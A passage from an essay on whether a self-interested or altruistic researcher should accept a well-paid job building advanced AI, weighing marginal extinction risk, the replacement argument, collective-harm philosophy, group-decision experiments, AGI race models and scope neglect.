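Equity needs a further discount because its value is uncertain. Suppose the same researcher receives shares with an even chance of being worth $6 million or nothing. The shares are worth $3 million on average, but under logarithmic utility the researcher would be just as happy with $1.65 million in cash. An employee confident that the company will succeed values the shares more, and so has more to lose by refusing.

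### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million loss per person in the worked example is close to the value of a statistical life that governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. This value puts a money figure on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure isn't what a person would accept in exchange for their life, and it works badly for large risks, because a person with $2 million can't pay $5 million to remove a 50% chance of death.

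*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American agencies value a life at about $10 million or more. At that value, a researcher who refuses the job in the worked example avoids only ten cents' worth of personal risk. If a treaty or a new safety technique made the whole field one percentage point safer, the benefit to the same researcher would be worth $100,000. A selfish person can therefore have a large stake in how humanity develops AI, even though their own decision to help develop it barely changes the risk they face.

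### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models how long society should keep using advanced AI. He supposes that the AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He chose both numbers for illustration and calls the risk figures "completely made up".

In Jones's example, each additional year of AI brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything. The extra year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six years' consumption, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money, and they should stop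 using AI when it reaches ten.

With logarithmic utility, the ratio rises very slowly. It equals 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it reaches ten only when consumption is about 55 times today's level. Getting there takes 40 years of growth at 10% and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction over those years, a risk that a society with these preferences should accept.

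People should stop much sooner if extra consumption loses its value faster. Economists measure that speed with a number, γ. Under logarithmic utility, γ is 1, and doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. When γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. The ratio is then 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of its starting level, and it reaches ten when consumption has grown by only 57%. People should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. When γ is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years and a 2% risk. If AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all, even under logarithmic utility, because a year's growth would be only five times the risk and the ratio is already six.

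When γ is 2, even infinite wealth doesn't make the gamble worth taking. In Jones's units, an average American's welfare is 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to become infinitely rich. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide about half of that benefit anyway, and with Jones's discounting, the acceptable risk falls to about 7%. With logarithmic utility, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and I think it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility at such extremes, even though it is convenient for comparing salaries.

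Population size doesn't affect these answers, because everyone shares in the growth and faces the risk. If everyone is alike, a selfish person and a perfectly impartial one should choose the same stopping point. The conflict in the worked example comes from the $3 million, which only the researcher receives.

Jones notes that the rich should be less willing to gamble than the poor. On Jones's figures, with a γ of 2, the average American should give up about 6% of their lifetime spending to remove a one-percentage-point risk of death, while someone who spends ten times as much should give up about 41%. A rich, selfish researcher therefore has an unusually strong reason to want the whole field to be careful. But their own job adds only about $12 to their expected personal loss, compared with ten cents for someone with average spending, so they still take it.

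### Selfish reasons to pay for safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's national income in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth more than a year's income to the average American.

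His main case assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for the decade. That figure is based only on the lives of people already alive, and including future generations would raise it.

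The result depends on guesses about how well the spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. On average the best amount to spend was 8.1% of national income, and in about 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

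The model's use of "selfish" assumes that everyone pays together. If 300 million people each pay $10,000, each of them gets the protection that $3 trillion can buy. Someone who pays alone gets only what $10,000 can buy, and would rather keep the money. So self-interest gives people a good reason to vote for a safety tax but little reason to donate or give up a salary on their own.

### The self-interested case for building it

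Fear of death can also be a reason to develop AI quickly, because AI might help people live longer. In Jones's first paper, with a γ of 2 and 10% growth, people should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would take away.

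In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill them. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, then increases life expectancy if

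(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life many centuries from now is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future by 3% a year. Applying that rate to the same choice between launching now and never launching lowers the limit to about 44%. He also allows for people who value each additional year less than the one before, and observes that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot.

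Most of his paper concerns when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study. If the danger is extreme and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best plan is never to launch.

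Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch of advanced AI, while people who are comfortable and secure lose less by waiting. A young, healthy and well-paid AI researcher is in the second group and so, by his reasoning, has some of the weakest selfish reasons to rush.

The analogy between heart surgery and launching superintelligence is seriously flawed because a heart patient consents to the operation, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would rather wait or never launch at all. Adding up life expectancy doesn't answer their objection. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent, though at 58 Haggstrom would have more to gain from haste than most people.

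When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that choosing the best timeline would require important considerations beyond this calculation, and the paper deliberately leaves out future generations. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper still expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish actors who want to survive should accept bigger gambles than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. A technique that halves the risk could lead someone to launch who would otherwise have waited.

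Bostrom's argument matters more to an altruistic researcher than to a selfish one. At 170,000 deaths a day, 80 people die about every 41 seconds. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, a researcher who brought a successful launch forward by 41 seconds would save about 80 people, as many as the expected deaths in the worked example. However, hurrying could also raise the risk by leaving less time for safety work. Those 41 seconds are worth about $3.40 to the researcher personally, even if each of the 1,360 extra years is as valuable as a year today, so a selfish researcher would still decide based on salary.

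## How much one researcher changes the risk

The worked example used a marginal risk of one in 100 million only to keep the arithmetic easy. A researcher with a real offer needs an estimate, and the simplest is an equal share of the total risk. If AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and 10,000 researchers are building it, each researcher's share is one in 100,000, a thousand times the figure in the example. Expected deaths from taking the job rise from 80 to 80,000, and the break-even weight, θ*, falls from 0.00375 to 0.00000375. Refusing the $3 million would cost $37.50 for each life saved, which most people would pay.

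The decision depends on the marginal risk, the difference that this one person makes, rather than on an equal share, which is an average. Suppose two officers each turn a key to launch a missile, so that each has an equal share of one half. If the launch needs both keys, either officer could have prevented it by refusing, but if one key is enough, neither could have prevented it alone. A researcher who would be replaced by someone equally able resembles an officer in the second case. Their average share may be one in 100,000 while their marginal risk is close to zero.

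### Counting in microdooms

People estimating one person's effect sometimes measure it in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, which is 8,000 expected deaths with 8 billion people alive. One researcher's equal share of the 10% risk is 10 microdooms, and the marginal risk in the worked example is 0.01 microdooms.

| Marginal risk, δ | Expected deaths | Cost of refusing, per life saved | θ* |
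|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microdooms | 80,000 | $37.50 | 0.00000375 |
| 1 microdoom | 8,000 | $375 | 0.0000375 |
| 0.01 microdooms | 80 | $37,500 | 0.00375 |
| 0.0001 microdooms | 0.8 | $3.75 million | 0.375 |

The online post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses three simple models to estimate how much one more safety researcher lowers the risk. The same methods would work for estimating how much someone's research raises it.

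The first model assumes that 100,000 safety researchers would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, that 350 people already work on it, and that each newcomer adds less than the one before. The reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so one more person achieves about

20% ÷ (350 × ln 100,000)

or 49 microdooms. The second model assumes that the existing 350 people cut the risk by 10 percentage points between them, and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good. The average is then 286 microdooms each, but someone in the middle of the field manages only 31. In the third, growing from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 percentage points in equal steps, and each newcomer contributes 10 microdooms.

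The post concludes that one more safety professional averts at least one microdoom, because all three models give higher figures. But nobody has measured how much the whole workforce reduces the risk. Each model starts from a guess that the total reduction is 10 or 20 percentage points and divides it up, so their agreement is weak evidence. If the true total were a hundredth of a percentage point, every figure would be at least a thousand times smaller.

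The estimate also depends on how many people will work on AI safety, which one commenter thought the post had probably undercounted. With 3,500 people instead of 350, the logarithmic model gives 5 microdooms instead of 49. The model also implies that the second person ever to work on AI safety cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, which is hard to believe.

A capabilities researcher who divides the total risk by the number of colleagues faces the same problems. Another problem, which the post's models leave out, is that somebody else may do the work if the researcher doesn't.

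### The replacement argument

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. William MacAskill applied the same reasoning to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), arguing that people should judge a job by comparing what happens if they take it with what happens if another candidate does. He used this argument to defend taking a lucrative job in a morally controversial industry and giving much of the money away.

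The economist James Miller thinks that markets are driving the development of superintelligence and that it will probably kill everyone. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, he argues that someone who shares this view can still morally justify working on AI capabilities, because the safety benefit of quitting depends only on how much better they are at the job than their replacement would be.

In full, the argument has four premises:

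- If the researcher refuses the job, the lab will hire someone else.
- The replacement will do the work just as well and just as soon.
- Refusing will have no other effect on the risk, such as influencing colleagues.
- If refusing would not lower the risk, taking the job is not wrong.

The claims about hiring, performance and influence are empirical, and if all of them hold exactly, δ is zero. But small departures from them matter a lot because the harm is so large.

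**Hiring.** When one qualified person leaves a labour market, employers raise pay slightly to fill the gap. Higher pay attracts other workers, but it also leads employers to do without some posts. In the standard model of supply and demand, total employment falls by

d ÷ (d + s)

of a person, where s measures how strongly the supply of qualified workers responds to pay and d measures how strongly employers' demand does. Suppose a 1% pay rise attracts 2% more qualified researchers and makes labs cut 0.5% of their posts. One refusal then removes 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or a fifth, of a researcher from the field. If a researcher normally adds 10 microdooms, refusing prevents two, or 16,000 expected deaths. If training new researchers takes years, s is close to zero at first, and a refusal removes almost a whole researcher until the newcomers arrive.

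High pay is a reason to doubt that replacements are plentiful. If equally good candidates were available, the lab could fill the job for much less than a $3 million premium. Companies do have other reasons to pay well, such as stopping staff from leaving with trade secrets, and some of the premium may be enjoyment of the job rather than money. But a highly paid researcher who claims that anyone could do their work should be able to explain why the lab pays them so much.

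If the replacement leaves another frontier lab, that lab has a vacancy, and the chain continues until somebody new enters frontier research or a post stays empty. If the newcomer would otherwise have worked on AI safety, the original refusal also takes a person away from safety work.

**Performance.** Let a be the risk that the researcher's own work would add, a′ the risk that the replacement's work would add, and r the chance that the lab finds a replacement. Then

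δ = a − r × a′

If the researcher would add 10 microdooms and the lab is certain to find a replacement who would add 95% as much, refusing still prevents half a microdoom, or 4,000 expected deaths. For δ to be as low as in the worked example, the replacement would have to add 99.9% as much.

By Miller's own test, the excuse that refusing an offer is pointless suits an easily replaced employee far better than a star. Labs generally make their largest offers to the people they find hardest to replace, so the excuse is weakest for the researchers who would lose the most by refusing.

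The replacement may also be less careful than the person who refuses. In that case a′ can exceed a, and refusing makes catastrophe more likely. Boris Johnson made a similar argument as British foreign secretary in 2016, when members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He told them that other Western countries with fewer scruples would fill the gap. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, quote him and say that such claims may often be excuses.

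Even a perfect replacement may take time to find. If a field of 10,000 people does without one of them for three months, its progress is delayed by about 13 minutes. Suppose each additional year for safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Those 13 minutes would then lower it by a quarter of a microdoom, preventing about 2,000 expected deaths. But if a successful superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, delaying it by 13 minutes could lead to about 1,500 more deaths, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Which effect is larger depends on how much the extra time improves safety, which the replacement argument doesn't cover.

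A researcher who publicly refuses a job may persuade others to refuse. If each refusal leads to another 0.2 refusals on average, and those have the same effect in turn, one refusal becomes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25, which is a small increase. If each leads to another 0.9, one refusal becomes ten. A well-known researcher might therefore reduce the risk more by setting an example than by withdrawing their own work, while an obscure researcher who quietly accepts a different offer has no such influence.

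Whether being replaceable excuses a person is a separate question from how much that person changes the risk. Andrew Fastow was the finance chief of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and he went to prison for his part in hiding its losses. Falk and his co-authors quote him as saying that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it". Many readers similarly feel that George, a chemist in a story by Bernard Williams, would not be excused for taking a weapons job just because a keener rival would otherwise get it.

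### Small shares and thresholds

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports both sides. Parfit rejected the idea that people should take credit for an equal share of what a group achieves. In his example, four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. A fifth person is willing to take a place on the platform, and one of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Equal division would credit this rescuer with 25 lives for staying and ten for leaving. But the fifth person would fill the empty place and the miners would still survive, so leaving saves ten more lives. Parfit thought it obvious that the rescuer should leave. By the same reasoning, dividing 10% by 10,000 gives the wrong number for a researcher who would be replaced.

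Parfit thought replaceable people can still act wrongly. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for any victim to notice, though together the presses cause agony. He argued that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong when it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Someone who accepts this can grant that δ is zero for every AI researcher and still blame them if their combined work causes a catastrophe. The altruism formula leaves out that kind of blame because it includes only the difference one person makes.

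In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan tried to show that ordinary expected value can handle many of these cases. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens farmers kill, but one customer in 25 triggers another order. Each customer has a one-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one death.

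The same reasoning can justify the average figure for AI researchers. Suppose a dangerous system will appear once the field has done some unknown amount of research. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that this amount is within what 10,000 people will do, and that it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Then the chance that one additional researcher's work takes the field past the threshold is one in 100,000, even if nobody knows whose work it was. This equals the 10% risk divided equally among the 10,000 people.

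Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. A supermarket that already throws away unsold meat won't order less because one customer stops buying it, and neither will the companies further up the chain. The chance that one purchase changes an order by 25 chickens can therefore be much smaller than one in 25, so the expected effect of that purchase can be well below the average. AI labs may have similar slack. For instance, if a lab already has more promising ideas than it has the computing power to test, another researcher with ideas adds little.

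His objection is factual, and the facts could also support the opposite conclusion. If most of the danger lies in the next few steps of AI research rather than those already taken, additional work is riskier than the average of past work. The marginal figure would then be higher than the equal share, at least for researchers whom no one would replace.

Julia Nefsky argues in reply to Kagan that some collective harms have no sharp trigger. There may be no single press of Parfit's button that turns bearable pain into agony, just as no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. If so, expected value cannot explain why pressing is wrong, because that explanation relies on each press having a small chance of a large effect. This is less of a problem for human extinction, which either happens or doesn't, than for a gradual loss of human control, like the one that Grace's customer brings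 slightly closer by hiring an AI lawyer. People could lose all their power without any one decision making a difference that they could identify.

### Killing mice in groups

Falk and his colleagues tested how people behave when they are unlikely to be pivotal, meaning that their own choice probably won't decide the outcome. They offered 124 people in Bonn €10 each to let a healthy young mouse die. Anyone who refused got nothing, and the mouse lived out its natural life of about two years. The participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. (Laboratories had bred the animals and no longer needed them, so all of them would have died without the experiment. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

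Another 128 people faced the same offer in groups of eight. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if even one member took the money. Everyone decided at the same time without knowing what the others had chosen.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% in the groups, where every mouse died. The difference is moderate and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it probably understates the effect of being in a group, because a group member whose choice was pivotal would kill eight mice instead of one. Falk and his co-authors estimate from the group members' choices and beliefs that only 8.9% would have taken the money if each had decided alone about eight mice.

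Their explanation has the same form as the altruism formula. A participant weighs €10 against how strongly they object to the deaths, multiplied by their chance of being pivotal. Some people would take €10 even if they alone decided. Their presence lowers everyone else's chance of being pivotal, so people with slightly stronger objections take the money too, which lowers that chance further. As expected, the participants who thought they were least likely to be pivotal were the most likely to take the money.

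Falk and his co-authors estimate that the death of eight mice was as bad for the average participant as losing about €71, but nobody received more than €10 for it. By that estimate, the average participant would have been better off if everyone had refused.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could take €10 or have €15 go to the charity. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% took the money. In groups of eight, where one person taking the money cancelled the whole group's €120 donation, 58.3% took it, and every group lost its donation. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but barely changed among people deciding alone.

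This suggests that people learned how little their own choice mattered. Given the mix of choices people made, the chance that one member's choice would decide the outcome in the first round was about 0.2%, and almost everyone guessed too high. Observers who made no choices themselves and were paid for accurate guesses made much the same mistake, so the participants probably didn't overestimate their influence out of self-interest. If AI researchers are similar, newcomers will overestimate how much their refusal matters, and experienced researchers will be more convinced by the excuse that someone else would replace them.

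Falk and colleagues also had the members of 30 groups choose in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones had done. This is closer to the situation of a researcher who can see that colleagues have already joined. While the donation was intact, about a third of participants took the money. Once someone had destroyed it, about 95% did. Among the people who went first, who could still hope to save the donation, 43.3% took the money in the first round and 76.7% did in the second, after most had seen their group's donation disappear.

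The experiments involved small sums of money rather than careers, and most participants were students. Group members also knew that one selfish choice would decide the outcome, whereas nobody knows whether a single AI researcher's choice would. The results are better evidence that people respond to being replaceable than of how strongly an AI researcher would respond.

### When the excuse fails

Some people refuse even when refusing achieves nothing. In both experiments, about 18% of the group members who were certain they could not change the outcome still gave up the €10. In the charity version that was only three of 17 people, so the exact percentage means little. A few may have misunderstood the rules, but others presumably thought they should not take part in the harm whatever the others did. *Let George Do It*, a paper on an experiment about good deeds, similarly distinguishes altruists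 who want to do the deed themselves from those who act only if nobody else will. The replacement argument should appeal mainly to the second group.

Social norms may also weaken the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) compared people's willingness to act selfishly when somebody else could otherwise take the same action and when nobody could. Participants were more inclined to be selfish if someone else could step in, but only where no social norm condemned the action. In the version published in 2023, Bartling and Özdemir were more cautious, saying only that the data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse.

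A market experiment supports that caution. In *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020), five buyers and five sellers traded for profit, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, each participant could trade only one unit, so refusing to trade saved a donation. In another, any participant could supply or buy everything on offer, so if one person declined a trade, someone else could always make it.

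When each person could trade only one unit, 16% tried to make trades that earned them next to nothing and cancelled a donation, compared with 83% when anyone could replace anyone. Participants disapproved of trading about equally in both markets, so those who traded were ignoring a norm they knew. The result was the same when Ziegler and his colleagues made up a market entirely of people with roughly average moral concern, so a few ruthless traders were not to blame. Participants also judged one another too harshly, because they mistook the effects of the market for a lack of scruples.

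Bartling and Özdemir's results suggest that a clear norm can restrain people, but Ziegler and colleagues show that disapproval alone may not be enough when competitors can take every opportunity. In AI research, labs compete directly and there is no clear norm against working at a frontier lab. Some people condemn such work, but many others admire it, so a researcher who joins a frontier lab can easily find respectable people who approve.

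In these experiments, a person who holds back is sometimes really replaced by someone else. Holzmann (2026) had people make purchases that caused carbon emissions, either as the only consumer in a market or as one of two. Emissions were higher with two consumers, and the pattern suggested that this was more because one bought what the other had left than because people expected the other to buy and used that as an excuse. A researcher may be right that somebody will take their place, but still be too quick to rely on it.

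### When every lab reasons this way

An AI lab can also use the replacement argument. Its competitors will carry on if it stops, so its executives may think that stopping would make the world no safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. More speed improves its chance of winning, while more safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

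When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, the expected value to them of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but they still race to achieve it.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm gains 100 by winning and loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the first AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. Every other firm's is −200, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. All the firms would prefer that nobody build AGI, which would leave each at zero. But if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather be the winner. Dziuda gives essentially this explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy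 school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, executives can sincerely call for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule that binds everyone could bring them all closer to the outcome they prefer. This doesn't mean that any particular executive is sincere.

The predicted effect of competition depends on how the race is modeled. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which the chance of catastrophe depends only on the competitor that accepts the fewest restrictions on its technology. A more careful competitor then reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions too. All competitors end up equally cautious, and the one that most wants to win determines how cautious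 they can be.

Adding competitors to this race makes it safer, provided there are already at least two and the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. With N equally matched competitors, the gain from slightly relaxing one's restrictions is proportional to (N − 1) ÷ N². This ratio falls from 0.25 with two competitors to 0.09 with ten, because one competitor's small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. In the 2026 model, adding firms makes the race less safe, mainly because the model divides a fixed stock of resources among more firms and lets them gain speed by giving up safety. A government that wanted to merge labs for safety would need to know which model is more accurate.

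Neither model describes an employee's incentives. A firm benefits from being first, while most researchers receive their salary whichever lab wins. A researcher can also find a good job in another field, whereas a company built around AGI may have no comparable alternative. The models explain why a lab may keep going when its leaders expect the race to end badly, but they don't show how much one resignation would slow the lab or whether its staff would be right to stay.

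If enough people left to slow a lab down, the replacement argument implies that rivals would make up for the lost work. In the 2026 model, however, when a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals slow down too because they have less need to hurry. Mass resignations are not a commitment by the firm, and rivals might hire the people who left. But if rivals did slow down, the total effect could be larger than the lab's own share of the work, rather than smaller, as the replacement argument assumes.

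A commenter on Miller's essay accepted that a worker who values survival above everything might gain nothing by quitting, but doubted that this was true of a chief executive, who decides how much the firm spends on making AI more capable. A board could replace the chief executive, but until it does, they can move thousands of people to different work, and their marginal risk may be thousands of times that of any employee.

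## What the weight means when billions are exposed

Suppose a researcher claims to care about society half as much as they care about themselves. They might mean that each stranger's loss counts half as much as their own, so eight billion losses add up. Or they could be treating society as one average citizen who counts half as much as they do. Nobody has to choose between these meanings in conversation, but they lead to opposite decisions about a job offer.

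If the altruism weight θ multiplies the sum of everyone's losses, the researcher in the worked example compares a gain of $3 million with θ × $800 million, and refuses the job at any weight above 0.00375. If θ multiplies the average loss, they compare $3 million with θ × ten cents, which is five cents at a weight of one half. They would refuse only if they cared more than 30 million times as much about society as about themselves.

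Averaging makes the number of victims irrelevant when everybody suffers the same loss. A disease that killed everyone in a village of 100 people would weigh as much as one that killed everyone on Earth. The average also depends on whom the researcher counts as society. If a factory's waste kills ten people in a town of 1,000, the average loss is 1% of a life. If the researcher counts the surrounding province of a million people, the average falls to 0.001%, but the total is still ten deaths.

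Few people would defend averaging once they saw this, but many seem to feel that way about distant disasters.

### Smith's earthquake

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith imagines that an earthquake swallows up China and everyone in it. A humane man in Europe who hears the news expresses sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculates about the effect on trade. Then he goes back to his business as calmly as if nothing had happened. But if he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would not sleep that night.

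In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, James Miller describes a modern version that he tells his students. An earthquake abroad kills more than 100,000 people, and someone watching the news while cooking cuts off the tip of a finger. The students admit that if they called their mother in distress and she asked what was wrong, they would mention the finger. Miller concludes that people care more about their own afflictions than about the suffering of strangers, whatever the scale.

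Miller stops there, but Smith goes on to ask whether the same man would sacrifice a hundred million lives to save his finger. He answers that "human nature startles with horror at the thought", and that the world has never produced a villain capable of it.

Smith thinks that feelings and conduct differ because benevolence is only a "feeble spark", too weak to overcome self-love. The man is restrained by his conscience, which Smith pictures as an impartial spectator who reminds him that he is one of a multitude and no better than anyone else. People obey this spectator less from love of mankind than from love of what is honourable and dread of deserving contempt. Smith compares this correction to the way we judge distance by sight. From his desk, a landscape of woods and mountains fills only a small window, but long habit has taught him to allow for the distance.

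If he is right, whether someone sleeps well tells us little about what they would do. A researcher who feels almost nothing about eight billion strangers might still refuse to endanger them. Nobody has asked Miller's students what they would trade, only what would upset them.

But conscience in Smith's sense involves more than a larger θ. He holds that nobody may injure another person for their own benefit, even if they would gain much more than the other would lose. A poor man may not steal from a rich one, even though he needs the money more. Someone with a weight of 1 who added up gains and losses would approve of that theft. Under Smith's rule, a researcher who saw the job as injuring people would refuse it, whatever the salary or the number of victims.

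Smith also thinks it is pointless to worry about people we can neither help nor harm, and compares them to the inhabitants of the moon. A researcher who is certain that someone else would do the work could use this argument as an excuse. The man in Smith's example also knows that his choice would kill people, whereas the researcher's choice almost certainly would not.

### Scope neglect

Scope neglect is the tendency for people's concern to grow far more slowly than the number of people harmed. In the best-known test, economists working for Exxon asked three separate groups what they would pay to protect migratory waterfowl from accidental death, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. One group considered 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and the third 200,000, but all three named essentially the same amount.

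Exxon faced claims for environmental damage and stood to benefit if surveys like this looked unreliable. One of the economists later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass the test. Economists still argue about the method. Whitehead (2024) defends his use of it against critics who accused him of a dozen mistakes. He concedes one, which he says doesn't change his conclusions, and calls most of the others fairly standard practice.

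Each person in the bird survey also saw only one number, and someone who hears only about 2,000 birds has little idea whether that is a lot. People tend to respond more to scale when they can compare several options, so part of the effect may come from how researchers ask the question.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people judged an intervention saving a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer people were at risk overall. They called this psychophysical numbing. It could matter a great deal to an AI researcher, because the 80 expected deaths in the worked example are one in 100 million of the people exposed and so may seem less serious than 80 deaths in a village of 100.

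The finding has not held up well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat two of the original studies in *Numbing or sensitization*, asking whether it is better to save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or out of 250,000. Three attempts at the first study found the opposite effect, and the overall outcome was mixed, according to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

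A related claim is that people give more to one identified victim than to a statistic. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people about this inconsistency before inviting them to donate. The lesson reduced total giving, because participants gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. But FORRT's entry on the paper records a 2024 replication by Maier and colleagues that found no difference in giving between the two kinds of victim in the first place. A pooled analysis of 41 studies did find an effect, but a very small one, with a correlation of 0.05.

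Some apparent scope neglect may come from a shortage of money. A commenter on *Scope insensitivity*, an online post, would pay $100 to save ten swans. At the same rate, saving 100,000 swans would cost $1 million, which the commenter doesn't have. Such a person may value every swan equally and still offer hardly more to save many than to save a few.

This excuse doesn't work for an experiment that comes much closer to the researcher's choice. In *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2016), one player decided how much of a good to provide. In one version, each unit gave one point to the decider and one to a poorer player, and took one point from each member of a group of payers. Deciders provided less when there were four payers than when there was one, but on average they chose the same amount for 4, 8, 16 and 32 payers.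 With 32 payers, they provided an average of 5.6 units, which gave the two winners 11.2 points in total and took 179.2 from the payers.

A decider gave up no more by sparing 32 people than by sparing four, so a limited budget can't explain why the extra 28 people made no difference. Selfishness doesn't explain it either. The same four economists had earlier run an experiment with 383 students in which some deciders had nothing to gain (Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2013, *Us and Them*). Those deciders provided about five units when one person paid, and about 3.4 when three, six or forty did. With forty payers, the poorer player gained 3.4 tokens on average while the group as a whole lost 132.6.

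The students were also more willing to impose a cost when more people shared it. In another game, Kesternich and her colleagues held the total cost of each unit fixed and divided it among the payers. Deciders provided about 27% more when six people split the cost than when one person bore all of it.

Schumacher and colleagues estimate that about 65% of their participants cared about everyone affected but ignored the size of a group in at least one kind of situation. They suggest, based on Smith's account of sympathy, that people sympathise by putting themselves in someone else's position. This is hard to do with a crowd, so people may imagine a single representative member instead.

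### Concern that grows with the square root

Andreoni, the economist behind the idea of warm glow, also measured how quickly people's concern for a group grows as the group gets larger. In *Giving gifts to groups* (2007), he had 120 people each make 24 decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and one to nine others. A token might be worth 20 cents to someone who kept it, or 10 cents to each of two other people if they passed it on. Everyone was paid according to one decision picked at random.

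Andreoni then fitted a formula in which giving x to each of n people is worth as much to the giver as giving one person

n^k × x

An exponent k of 1 means the giver cares about the total, and 0 means they care about the average. The best fit for the whole group was 0.68, so giving a dollar to each of two people was worth about as much as giving $1.60 to one. Excluding the 11 who were perfectly selfish, 17% of individuals cared about the total, 25% about the average, and 58% were somewhere between.

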